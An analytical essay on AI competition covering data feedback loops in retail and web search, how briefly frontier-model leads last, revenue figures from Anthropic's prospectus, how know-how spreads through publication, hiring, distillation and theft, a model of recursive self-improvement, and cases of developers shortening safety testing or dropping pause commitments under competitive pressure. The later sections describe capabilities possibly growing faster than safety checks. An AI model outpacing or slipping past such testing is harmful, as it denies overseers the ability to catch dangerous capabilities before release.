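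In statistical theory, avoidable error should shrink in proportion to 1/√*N* + 1/√*T*, where *N* here is the number of products and *T* is the number of weeks of sales history. Four times as many weeks would halve the part of the error that comes from a short history.

Longer histories improved the forecasts, with diminishing returns. Adding more products made almost no difference, except in small lines, such as a new one with only a few thousand products. The forecasting team often didn't train on all the data it had and tended to see the growing volume as an engineering problem rather than a benefit.

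If the length of the data history is what matters, a head start loses value over time. Suppose a rival begins selling the same product a year after Amazon. Under the formula, Amazon's error from limited history is 29 percent lower than the rival's when Amazon has two years of data and the rival has one. It is only 5 percent lower when Amazon has ten years and the rival has nine.

Amazon's forecasts also improved for reasons unrelated to these two measures of data. Bajari and colleagues think it helped that the team learned to build better models and had better computing infrastructure.

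The study is weaker evidence about the whole loop, because it didn't test whether having more customers improves forecasts. Its theoretical model assumes that a product's sales volume doesn't affect the percentage error. Some of the measured benefit of longer histories may also have come from improvements in Amazon's technology. Two of the four researchers worked for Amazon and the other two were its contractors, and a large retailer has an interest in showing that its data gives it little advantage.

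Returns from more data also flatten at different points for different tasks. Bajari and colleagues cite work by de Fortuny and colleagues in which a program for classifying data sometimes kept improving beyond 500 million entries.

### Search engines

Web search should be one of the best cases for the loop, because every click helps show which results people found useful. In 2024 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying browser and phone companies to make it the default. The court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on remedies reports that, as a result, users enter nine times as many queries on Google as on all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices. One of Google's main ranking systems uses 13 months of clicks and queries, an amount that Microsoft's Bing would need more than 17 years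 to collect.

Google also receives a much wider range of queries. In a week's sample of 3.7 million different phrases entered on Google or Bing, 93 percent appeared only on Google and 4.8 percent only on Bing. The first few clicks on an unusual query may give a search engine a lot of useful information, while another search for "facebook.com" adds little. Judge Amit Mehta concluded that extra queries improve Google's results and attract more users, while its rivals remain short of both queries and users.

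In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) measured the strength of each step in this loop. They tracked how often people clicked the top result for 43,991 search terms that were new to Bing, as Bing gained experience with each term. To isolate the effect of data, they counted only differences in clicks that came from changes in the top result.

Their formula implies that going from one search to ten raises the click rate by about 1.4 percentage points. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 raises it by about 2 points but takes a thousand times as many extra searches. They estimate that Bing's average click rate would rise from 23.5 to 24.8 percent if it had all of Google's data.

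Earlier studies, as Allcott and colleagues report them, found effects of a similar size. He and colleagues (2017) found that going from 300 to 1,900 searches raised the click rate by about 2 points, compared with Allcott and colleagues' estimate of 1.5. Schaefer and Sapi (2023) found that going from one search to 5,000 raised it by 3 to 5 points, compared with Allcott and colleagues' 6.1.

In the next step of the loop, better results are supposed to attract more users. Allcott and colleagues recruited 2,354 people and tracked their searches with a browser extension. They paid some Google users $10 to switch to Bing for two weeks. For part of this group, the extension reversed the order of Bing's results on every page, so the best result usually came last.

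People noticed and rated Bing's quality lower, but Bing's market share in this group fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That fall could be due to chance, although the data are also consistent with a fall of up to 9 points. If scrambled results drive away so few users, a 1.3-point rise in the click rate probably won't attract many.

Familiarity mattered more. When Google users simply had to choose a search engine, only 1.2 percent chose Bing. Of those who had taken $10 to use it for two weeks, 33 percent kept it after the payments stopped, often because it was better than they had expected. Allcott and colleagues then combined their results in a simulation of the American desktop market, in which Google and Bing are the only competitors:

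| Change | Bing's market share |
|---|---|
| **None** | 11% |
| **Google shares its click and query data** | 11% |
| **Chrome users must choose a search engine** | 12% |
| **Users know how good both search engines are** | 20% |
| **Users know this, pay attention and can switch without effort** | 24% |
| **Bing is the default in every browser** | 50% |

Even in the fifth case, where users choose freely and are well informed, sharing data would add only about 0.1 percentage points to Bing's market share. On these estimates, Google's market share depends much more on defaults and habit than on data.

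Mehta had read an earlier version of the study and replied that it covers only desktop computers, where Bing is about as good as Google. Bing is much worse on mobile devices and might gain more there. Smaller search engines, which start with less data, might also gain more than Bing. These are fair objections, and Allcott and colleagues call their own analysis of data speculative because it requires strong assumptions. The researchers had ties to both companies. Microsoft supplied the search records, three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and another had been a litigation consultant for Google.

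The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Mehta had to decide whether Google's contracts had given it useful data that its rivals couldn't get, and the evidence for that is strong. Allcott and colleagues asked how many users would switch if a large rival got the data now. Google's data could have given it a real advantage in quality without that being the main reason people stay.

A better method can also replace a lot of data. Google trained its ranking model RankEmbed on a hundredth of the data used for earlier models and got better results. RankEmbed was especially helpful for rare queries, where Google's advantage in data was largest.

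### The data Google must share

In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta ordered Google to share some of its data with qualified competitors. Google must provide one snapshot of information from its search index, the database of web pages from which it selects results. It must also provide the records of searches and clicks behind two of its ranking systems, at least twice, up to a limit. It does not have to share its ranking models, its advertising data or the data it uses to train generative AI. The judgment lasts six years.

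The order could show what happens when rivals get the leader's data, but it hasn't yet. In May 2026 Mehta declined to suspend it during Google's appeal, partly because compulsory sharing was still months away (MLex, 2026, *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit*). At the end of October he was worried about continuing delays in the preparations (Koenig, 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*). The Justice Department has appealed too, and the appeals court will hear arguments in January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*).

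Privacy rules may make the shared data less useful. One method, k-anonymity, removes records that too few people have in common, so rare queries are the most likely to be removed. When Google shared search data under a European law, its privacy filters left out 99 percent of queries. If the American order has little effect on market shares, that may be because rivals never got the most valuable data.

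Sharing can also weaken the incentive to improve a product. An economist who testified for Google argued that the company would invest less if it had to share the benefits with rivals, and that rivals would copy instead of inventing. Mehta narrowed the order in response to this concern, but he thought competition in AI would force Google to keep investing anyway.

### What carries over to frontier AI

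Mehta heard evidence in 2025 that Google's Gemini had no distinct advantage over other chatbots in factual accuracy or on other technical tests. This suggests that search data does not give its owner a large advantage in AI, because Google would then have been expected to have the best chatbot by a wide margin.

One reason is that developers begin by training a model mostly on text from the web. Google considered adding its records of searches and clicks at this stage but decided the benefit wasn't worth the cost. Witnesses from Microsoft and OpenAI testified that their companies don't use such records for this purpose either. Google does use some search data later, when it adapts Gemini to write the summaries above search results, but nobody showed the court how much this helps.

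Search data matters more when a chatbot retrieves current web pages and bases its answer on them, which developers call grounding. An OpenAI executive estimated that slightly more than half of what people want from ChatGPT depends on uncommon queries, which search engines with little data handle badly. A developer without a good search index needs access to someone else's. In 2025 ChatGPT relied on Bing's, according to *Microsoft’s Monopoly on Bing Search Data* (2025) from the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies.

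The order against Google may not solve this problem. It also requires Google to supply competitors with search results. Koenig (2026) reported in *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* that the committee of experts overseeing the order told the court that AI companies could receive these results but that Google could block their use for grounding.

Much valuable text is no longer free to collect, but rivals can often license the same material. In 2024 the discussion site Reddit sold access to its posts to Google and, a few months later, to OpenAI. Such deals favour companies with money rather than companies that already have the most data. An exclusive contract, however, could keep a rival out altogether. A hospital or bank could also keep rivals out by refusing to sell its private records, although it might then gain more than the AI developer.

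**Synthetic data.** Developers can also get training material from a rival's model, which is called distillation, or have their own models generate it. The second method works best when a computer can check the answers. In January 2025, DeepSeek gave a model called R1-Zero problems in mathematics and programming, let it try many solutions, and rewarded those that reached the right answer. Its score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 percent without any human examples of how to reason. This kind of training is limited by computing power rather than by the number of users. It is harder to use for work that a computer can't easily mark, such as legal advice, where developers still need people's judgments.

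AI agents carry out tasks over many steps, such as finding and fixing a bug in a program. Records of their work may provide the strongest case for the loop in frontier AI, because they can include the request, each action the agent took and whether the user accepted the result. Web pages rarely contain all of this.

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with AI features, reported in September 2025 that it had trained its code-suggestion model on programmers' decisions to accept or reject suggestions. The new version made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28 percent more often. The company's own figures show that data improved the product, but not that the improvement took customers from rivals or would continue as more data came in.

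Frontier developers evidently want this kind of data. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking users of its consumer products whether it could train on their conversations and coding sessions. It said it would keep users' data for up to five years if they agreed and 30 days if they refused. The change didn't apply to business customers. Much of the most valuable work happens inside businesses, so a developer can have many users and still be unable to learn from some of their most useful records.

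A rival without those records can pay people to perform and record similar tasks, or build practice environments in which agents generate their own records. Nobody outside the leading companies has measured how well these substitutes work, so agent data may still give a leader an advantage that search data didn't.

Agents could also make it harder to win customers from a competitor. An agent that has learned how a company's software and staff work will be more useful there than a new one, even if the new one is better in general. Because this learning is specific to each customer, it helps every developer, not just the leader, keep its existing customers.

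### China's population as a source of data

Lee applied the loop to a whole country, expecting China's large population and its many mobile payments to give Chinese companies better products. But companies can also collect data abroad, as Google does when it trains its ranking systems on clicks from users all over the world. The kind of data also matters. Payment records help detect fraud or decide who gets a loan, but they would do little to help a language model write software.

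Husanjot Chahal, Ryan Fedasiuk and Carrick Flynn made a similar objection about military AI in *Messier than Oil*, a 2020 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They argued that people who compare data to oil treat all data as interchangeable. A large population produces a lot of consumer data, but much of it has no military use. Armed forces can't use millions of shopping records to train a system to recognise submarines by sonar. They need sonar recordings of submarines and people who can label them correctly.

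The paper came out before general-purpose language models became important. Armed forces can now adapt models that companies developed for civilian customers, so commercial data may matter more to military AI than it did in 2020. But those models learn mostly from web text, and developers in both countries can collect much of the same text regardless of their country's population.

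## How long leads in AI last and how know-how spreads

Aschenbrenner thought leading developers could stay years ahead if they kept their know-how secret. Test results, company accounts and court cases since 2023 give some evidence of how long leads last and how know-how gets out.

### How long one model stays in front

The most useful record of who leads is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines results from dozens of benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one score for each model. A simple average wouldn't work, because few models take every test and some tests are much harder than others. The index instead gives each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, gives each model a capability *C*, and assumes that the model's share of correct answers will be

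1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should therefore get half the answers right. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known results. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. The top score has risen by about 15 points a year since the spring of 2024.

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed 17 times after Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. The median model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

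Companies hold the lead for longer than individual models do, because a company's new model often overtakes its previous one. In Epoch AI's table, an OpenAI model had the highest score from August 2025 to mid-June 2026, when the table ends, except for about three weeks after Google released Gemini 3 Pro. Four times in that period, one OpenAI model replaced another at the top.

Even this understates how close the race is, since the leaders' margins are much smaller than the error in the index. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. In Epoch's later table GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead again by 0.3 points, but the uncertainty range for each model is more than 11 points wide, so nobody can tell from these scores which company was leading.

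We should also expect the lead to change often among equally good developers. If three of them each release a better model every five months, at evenly spaced times, the lead changes about every seven weeks without anyone gaining or losing an advantage in know-how.

The lead seems to have kept changing hands since June. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi judged that Anthropic's models went through a rough patch in the third quarter, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed people, and that Claude Opus 5.5 then put Anthropic back in front. This is one close observer's opinion.

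A more serious gap is that the index covers almost only models that outsiders can test. The table lists a Google DeepMind system called AI Co-Mathematician as unreleased and gives it no score. If a company uses a better model internally for months before releasing it, its lead is longer than the index can show, and a company that spends longer on safety testing looks further behind than it is. The index also leaves out price and speed, and its mix of tests changes. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes seven additions in one summer, and such changes can alter the scores of older models.

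### How far behind the followers are

The top position in AI can change every few weeks even when only a small group of developers can compete for it. Researchers assess whether outsiders can catch up by measuring how long ago the leaders first reached the outsiders' current scores.

Many of the followers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the index. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points. One well-timed release can move such an average by a month, so the difference isn't good evidence that the gap is growing.

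More recent comparisons on particular skills give longer lags. The table combines the May estimate with two later ones in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and one for Chinese models from Epoch AI:

| Comparison | How far the followers trail |
|---|---|
| **Open-weight and closed models, overall index** | 4 months |
| **Open-weight and closed models, cyber tasks** | 6 to 7 months |
| **Open-weight and closed models, judging photos of furniture assembly** | About 7 months |
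| **Chinese and American models, overall index** | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

The measured gap between open and closed models can depend as much on the choice of tests as on the models. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier on the index used in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). On Epoch's index, the first closed model to score at least as high came out seven months before GLM-5.2. Developers may train their models with well-known public tests in mind, which would make followers look closer than they are, but the difference between the two estimates could also come from ordinary error.

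Customers care more about useful work than scores, and followers seem to have improved at useful work too. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) surely exaggerate when they claim that nobody used DeepSeek's R1, the open model that caused a sensation in January 2025, for economically valuable work. But they also found that by August 2026 open models such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth.

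Epoch's table also gives a rough test of whether followers need as much computing power as the leader did. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, after an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ training calculations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 149.7 in April 2026, with about a seventh as many. At the rate of improvement Aschenbrenner assumed, matching GPT-5 eight months later should have taken a little under half as much computing power. DeepSeek therefore needed less than general progress would predict, whether because of its own discoveries or because it learned from others.

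Having more chips doesn't by itself determine which model scores higher. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, came out a month before GPT-5 and took more than seven times as much computing power by the same estimates, but it scored about 3 points lower.

These estimates cover a model's own training but not the experiments that came before it, and Epoch labels the ones for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. DeepSeek had also matched a former leader. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released a day before DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored more than 11 points higher than DeepSeek's model. The evidence so far suggests that know-how at any given level spreads within months, but that the leaders advance further in that time.

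### Who gets the revenue

The race could still be winner-takes-most if a lead of a few months brought in most of the money. The best evidence is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October to sell shares to the public for the first time. Figures in a prospectus are more reliable than leaked ones because a company is legally liable for what it tells investors. Auditors also check the annual accounts, though usually not the quarterly ones.

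Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. An amended filing in November extended the figures to September 2026. Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, up from $11.6 billion in the second quarter, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

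OpenAI has published no comparable accounts, so a comparison has to use run rates, which project a year's revenue from a recent month or quarter. OpenAI's finance chief put its annualized revenue at more than $20 billion for 2025. Anthropic's run rate was about $8 billion, less than half of OpenAI's, based on multiplying its revenue for the last quarter of 2025 by four. The quarter's revenue is calculated from figures in CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*.

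The same calculation for Anthropic gives $19 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $46 billion in the second and $68 billion in the third. Press reports put OpenAI at more than $40 billion in mid-August, so Anthropic had probably overtaken it by the summer. But at the end of September, Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI near $70 billion. The two OpenAI figures are hard to reconcile unless its sales jumped within weeks, and it isn't clear which company is ahead now.

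In less than a year, the company with less than half the leader's revenue matched or passed it. Business customers had already shifted once. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025) reports that OpenAI's share of business use fell from 50 percent in 2023 to 25 percent in 2025, while Anthropic had 32 percent and Google 20 percent. The figures match a survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, and they exclude consumers, among whom OpenAI is much stronger.

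The market is therefore concentrated in a group of companies that keep overtaking each other. Anthropic's sales also depend on renewing its lead. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Customers pay for the newest models, so a company has to profit quickly from an advantage that a rival can match in four months.

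But even a short lead can be worth a lot. Vercel runs a platform that lets programmers send requests to many companies' models. Open models processed more than half of the text on the platform in August 2026, up from 13 percent in April, but Anthropic still received nearly two thirds of the spending, according to TechCentral.ie. Customers seem to use cheap models for routine work and pay much more for the hardest tasks. These figures come from a single platform for programmers, and programming is Anthropic's strongest market, so the split may be different elsewhere.

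The leaders can earn high revenue without keeping most of the gains. Morningstar, an investment research firm, estimates that the price of a fixed amount of AI work at a fixed quality fell by 97 percent between the end of 2024 and late 2026. When prices fall like this, much of the benefit goes to customers. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second.

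Customers may also become harder to win away as they build their work around one company's products. Anthropic's existing customers increased their spending about ninefold in a year, as measured by net revenue retention. This suggests rapid growth more than loyalty, because the measure would also be high if they had increased their spending with every supplier. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Any of them could move much of their work to a rival with a better model.

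### What chips and capital add

If know-how spreads within months, something else must explain why so few companies reach the top, and money is an obvious candidate. According to CNN Chile, computing and infrastructure accounted for $18.8 billion of Anthropic's $34.5 billion in operating expenses between January and September 2026.

A frontier developer needs chips to train models, run the experiments that lead to better methods, and answer customers' requests. A follower can use fewer chips for training and experiments by copying what others have found, but copying does little to reduce the number it needs for answering requests. If a company with an excellent model runs out of chips, it has to turn customers away.

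Anthropic had to pay for this in the third quarter, when it bought $5 billion of computing capacity on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* lists this as a main cause of its operating loss. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts Anthropic's total commitments at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

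Few companies could get financing for such commitments. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from its share sale in November and another $26 billion from six companies that make chips or run data centres, including Nvidia and Google's parent, Alphabet. Investors provided this money because Anthropic already had good models and fast-growing sales. In this way, a temporary advantage in know-how can become an advantage in capital, which lasts longer.

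The need for capital doesn't fully close the group to newcomers, though, because developers can rent chips, even from a competitor. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion to rent chips from SpaceXAI, which makes the rival Grok models, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. SpaceXAI apparently expected to earn more from renting out these chips than from using them for Grok, which fits the evidence from Grok 4 that chips are worth less to a company with weaker methods.

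Developers need a great deal of computing power to stay in the leading group and serve their customers, but know-how affects who leads within the group, and a developer outside it can match last year's leader with far fewer chips. The record supports a weaker claim than Anthropic's policy paper, which called every other advantage "irrelevant" without enough computing power.

### How know-how leaves a leader

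Know-how spreads between developers in several ways, which differ in how much they pass on and whether the leader can stop them.

The simplest way for know-how to spread is publication. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 but didn't publish the method behind it. Four months later DeepSeek released R1 with a paper explaining how to train such a model by rewarding correct answers, and any developer could then follow the same steps. OpenAI had gained only a few months by keeping its method secret. A company that keeps a discovery secret can't stop a rival from finding it independently and publishing it, and knowing that something is possible makes it easier to find.

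Researchers also take what they know with them when they change jobs, which can include things that papers rarely contain, such as which experiments failed. In the summer of 2025, after its Llama 4 models had disappointed, Meta hired researchers from OpenAI and other competitors for a new laboratory, and made Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT, its chief scientist. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, which scored 154.6 on Epoch's index, a level that OpenAI had first reached four months earlier. Meta had also spent heavily on chips, so the hiring doesn't explain all of its progress, but other companies with many chips, such as xAI, were further behind at the time.

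In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a leader's model, so it needs no contact with the leader's staff. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude. Anthropic competes with these companies and was also asking for tighter controls on China. Its accusation doesn't show how much the Chinese models improved as a result.

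A leading AI company can block suspicious accounts, but it can't stop distillation completely without refusing to sell its models' answers. It also earns money from distillation. Asianet Newsable reports that Anthropic has been trying to limit distillation but hasn't disclosed how much of its revenue comes from customers who do it. If the share is large, some of Anthropic's growth has come from customers using its models' answers to train competing ones.

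A developer that releases an open-weight model gives away the finished product, so other companies can improve it without paying for the first and most expensive part of the training. In March 2026 the code-editor company Cursor acknowledged that it had built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. Here an American company built on a Chinese competitor's work, whereas most warnings about leaks concern American know-how reaching China. The leading developers keep their best models closed, so open-weight releases mainly help followers learn from each other.

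Thieves can obtain technology that a company has never released. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. While involved with companies in China, he had copied thousands of pages about the chips and computer systems on which Google trains its AI. The case shows how much one employee can take, though it did not concern the weights of a finished model. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors about spying by hackers working for governments, its own employees, and people who might get a job there under a false identity, as CBS News reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

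It is hard to say how much of the followers' progress comes from each of these routes and how much from their own research. Closing one route may not slow them much if the others stay open. Distillation and open weights, however, work only once a developer has let outsiders use a model. A company that kept its best model for its own researchers would be exposed mainly to theft, staff moves and independent discovery, so its lead could last longer than the record of released models suggests.

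### When AI does the research

This possibility matters most for the strongest argument that know-how could decide the race. According to this argument, past leads were short because people did the research, and people in different companies work at similar speeds. If a leader's AI could do the research instead, better AI would produce better research, which would produce still better AI, a process AI developers call recursive self-improvement. A lead of a few months might then be enough to win permanently.

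Suppose developer A is four months ahead of developer B, and both make one unit of progress a month. B is then four units behind. If both keep that pace, B will still be four units behind in two years and will still reach each level four months after A.

Now suppose that A reaches the level at which AI can do its research today, and that from then on A's speed doubles every six months. B reaches the same level in four months, and its speed then doubles every six months too. After *t* months A has made (6/ln 2)(2^(*t*/6) − 1) units of progress, and B follows the same curve four months later. This gives:

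| Time from now | B's gap if progress is constant | B's gap if progress accelerates | Time B needs to reach A's present level |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Now** | 4 units | 4 units | 4 months |
| **1 year** | 4 units | 13 units | 4 months |
| **2 years** | 4 units | 51 units | 4 months |

After two years of acceleration, A's four-month lead over B amounts to more than four years of progress at today's speed, but it is still a four-month lead. If A reached a limit and stopped, B would catch up four months later.

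Acceleration therefore isn't enough to make a lead permanent. A would also have to use its temporary lead to hold B back, for example by taking B's customers, buying the chips B needs or, if A is a state, disabling B's computers. Alternatively, A could accelerate faster than B because it has more chips. If B's speed doubled only every seven months, B would reach A's two-year level six and a half months after A did, and the delay would keep growing.

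Leaks would help B catch up, but they help less when progress is fast. If leaks let B copy everything A knew with a two-month delay, B would still be about 29 units behind at the end of the second year. A follower only a few months behind could be hopelessly outclassed in a conflict. Earlier evidence on short leads can't refute this part of the argument, because a four-month lag never meant as large a gap in capability as it would here.

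Whether progress would accelerate depends on how strongly it feeds back into research. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Each time its methods become twice as efficient, a developer can run twice as many AI researchers, but the remaining discoveries are harder to make. Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. If *r* is 1.25, each doubling takes 13 percent less time than the last, and progress accelerates. If *r* is 0.8, each takes 19 percent more time, and progress slows even though AI does all the research.

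The shortage of chips could also weaken the feedback, because automated researchers would have to share the same computers to run their experiments, however many they proposed. The developer with the most computing power would then benefit most from automated research, and a lead in know-how would matter less than Aschenbrenner expected.

Anthropic has published more about its own use of AI in research than most companies. In September 2026 it reported that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and people still supervised the work. Claude also wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September, according to Financial Express' account of Anthropic's amended prospectus.

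Neither number measures how fast Anthropic is progressing. A company can have AI write nearly all its code and still wait just as long for experiments, decisions and safety tests. Anthropic looked for a sustained doubling of its pace of progress and didn't find one. It had said in June that AI systems were not yet designing and building their successors by themselves, though this "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for" (Fortune, 2026).

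By November Anthropic was less reassuring. It told investors in the amended prospectus that its future models might soon meet its own definition of sharply accelerated progress due to AI, though it hadn't found that any current model did, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. A company selling shares has a reason to make its technology sound powerful, but it can also be sued for misleading investors, so the statement deserves some weight.

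There is little sign so far in the competition itself that automated research secures a lead. Anthropic seems to have lost ground to OpenAI in the same quarter that it reported how much research Claude was leading. OpenAI also uses AI in its research, and when rivals automate at about the same time, they can all speed up without changing rank. As the example shows, once progress accelerates, this would remain true only if they stayed very close together.

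Companies may act on the strong version before anyone has confirmed it. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, automating AI research is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. A company that believes this has a reason to hurry even if leads have always been short, because it expects the next one to last.

Anthropic acknowledged in the same filing that its models' abilities could then grow faster than it can develop and test safety measures. It also admitted that it hadn't always recognised past accelerations straight away and might miss a future one. Outsiders would probably notice even later, because they mostly see released models, and a developer whose research was speeding up would have good reason to use its best model internally first.

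## Cases in which developers reduced safety margins

To judge whether competition has led developers to give up precautions, we need to know in each case which precaution the developer reduced, whether the developer or a witness named competition as the reason, and what else could explain the decision.

Weakening a safeguard already in use is different from weakening a promise about future ones. Weakening a promise doesn't make today's models more dangerous, but it removes a limit that might have held when stopping became expensive.

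### Shorter testing at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4 but now sometimes had less than a week. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the Financial Times's eight sources also described less thorough tests with fewer resources.

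If the sources were right, OpenAI reduced a precaution it was already using. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers found some of the model's dangerous capabilities only after two months. Tests lasting a few days could miss such capabilities.

Press accounts linked OpenAI's hurry to competition, and City AM named Google, Meta and xAI as the rivals OpenAI was trying to stay ahead of. OpenAI gave a different reason, telling the Financial Times that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

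Four days after the newspaper's report, OpenAI published a fuller version of this argument in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets rules for models that could cause severe harm. It wrote that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often with less new training, so it needed automated tests that it could run on every release, backed by occasional "deep dives" such as tests by human experts. If each release is a small step beyond the last, six months of testing for each would be excessive, and the comparison with GPT-4 exaggerates the loss of caution.

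Automated tests mostly detect problems their designers thought to look for, so automation doesn't fully resolve the concern. Deep dives could find more, but OpenAI doesn't require one for every release.

Frequent releases may also be a response to rivals. If a model typically leads Epoch AI's index for only seven weeks, the lead would change three or four times during six months of testing. A company that wants to stay ahead can't easily keep a testing schedule it set when it had no close rivals, even if nobody mentions a competitor when setting the new one.

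### The clause about rivals in OpenAI's rules

The same framework contains a clause about competitors. OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. A High model makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and a Critical model creates a new kind of threat. "Severe harm" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model and while it is still developing a Critical one.

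The clause applies if another frontier developer develops or releases such a model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI writes that it could then "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area". It must first rigorously confirm that the other developer has done this. It must also judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

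Paraphrases can make the clause sound looser. Rodriguez (2026), in a podcast episode on slowing AI down, says OpenAI's own rules read, "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well." Those words aren't in the clause, and the paraphrase omits all of the clause's conditions. OpenAI's own blog post about the framework describes a rival that "releases a high-risk system", whereas the framework also covers a rival that has only developed one.

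The requirement to stay more protective than the rival would keep two developers with the same rule from taking turns undercutting each other. But a careless third developer could still pull both down to just above its own level of protection. Similarly, in Polborn's model, the developer most willing to take risks sets the level for everyone.

The condition about overall risk also weakens as the number of developers grows. Suppose a careless company has already created a 20 percent chance of severe harm, and each of five others would add one percentage point by relaxing its safeguards. Each could claim that its one-point increase makes no meaningful difference, but together they would add five points.

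Another passage in the framework lets OpenAI consider rivals' models in ordinary decisions. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' models. The passage doesn't repeat the clause's conditions, so OpenAI could accept somewhat weaker safeguards because a similar model is already on the market, without having to announce it.

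In this case OpenAI itself named its rivals' behaviour as a reason to require less. However, it weakened a commitment rather than a safeguard, and it doesn't appear to have announced any adjustment under the clause. There is also an argument for the clause unrelated to winning, which is that strict safeguards on OpenAI's model may protect few people if anyone can get the same dangerous help from another company's.

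Some critics thought the framework had a more basic weakness. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes how the framework handles the level of assurance OpenAI needs, and concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment." If so, the clause relaxed rules that were already weak.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Anthropic dropped this promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

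The reason Anthropic gives in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a collective action problem. The total danger from AI depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer paused while careless ones continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

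Of the four cases, this is the clearest statement by a developer that it gave up a safety commitment because of competition. But Anthropic was responding to what it expected rivals to do. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careless competitor had pulled ahead, "has not yet arisen".

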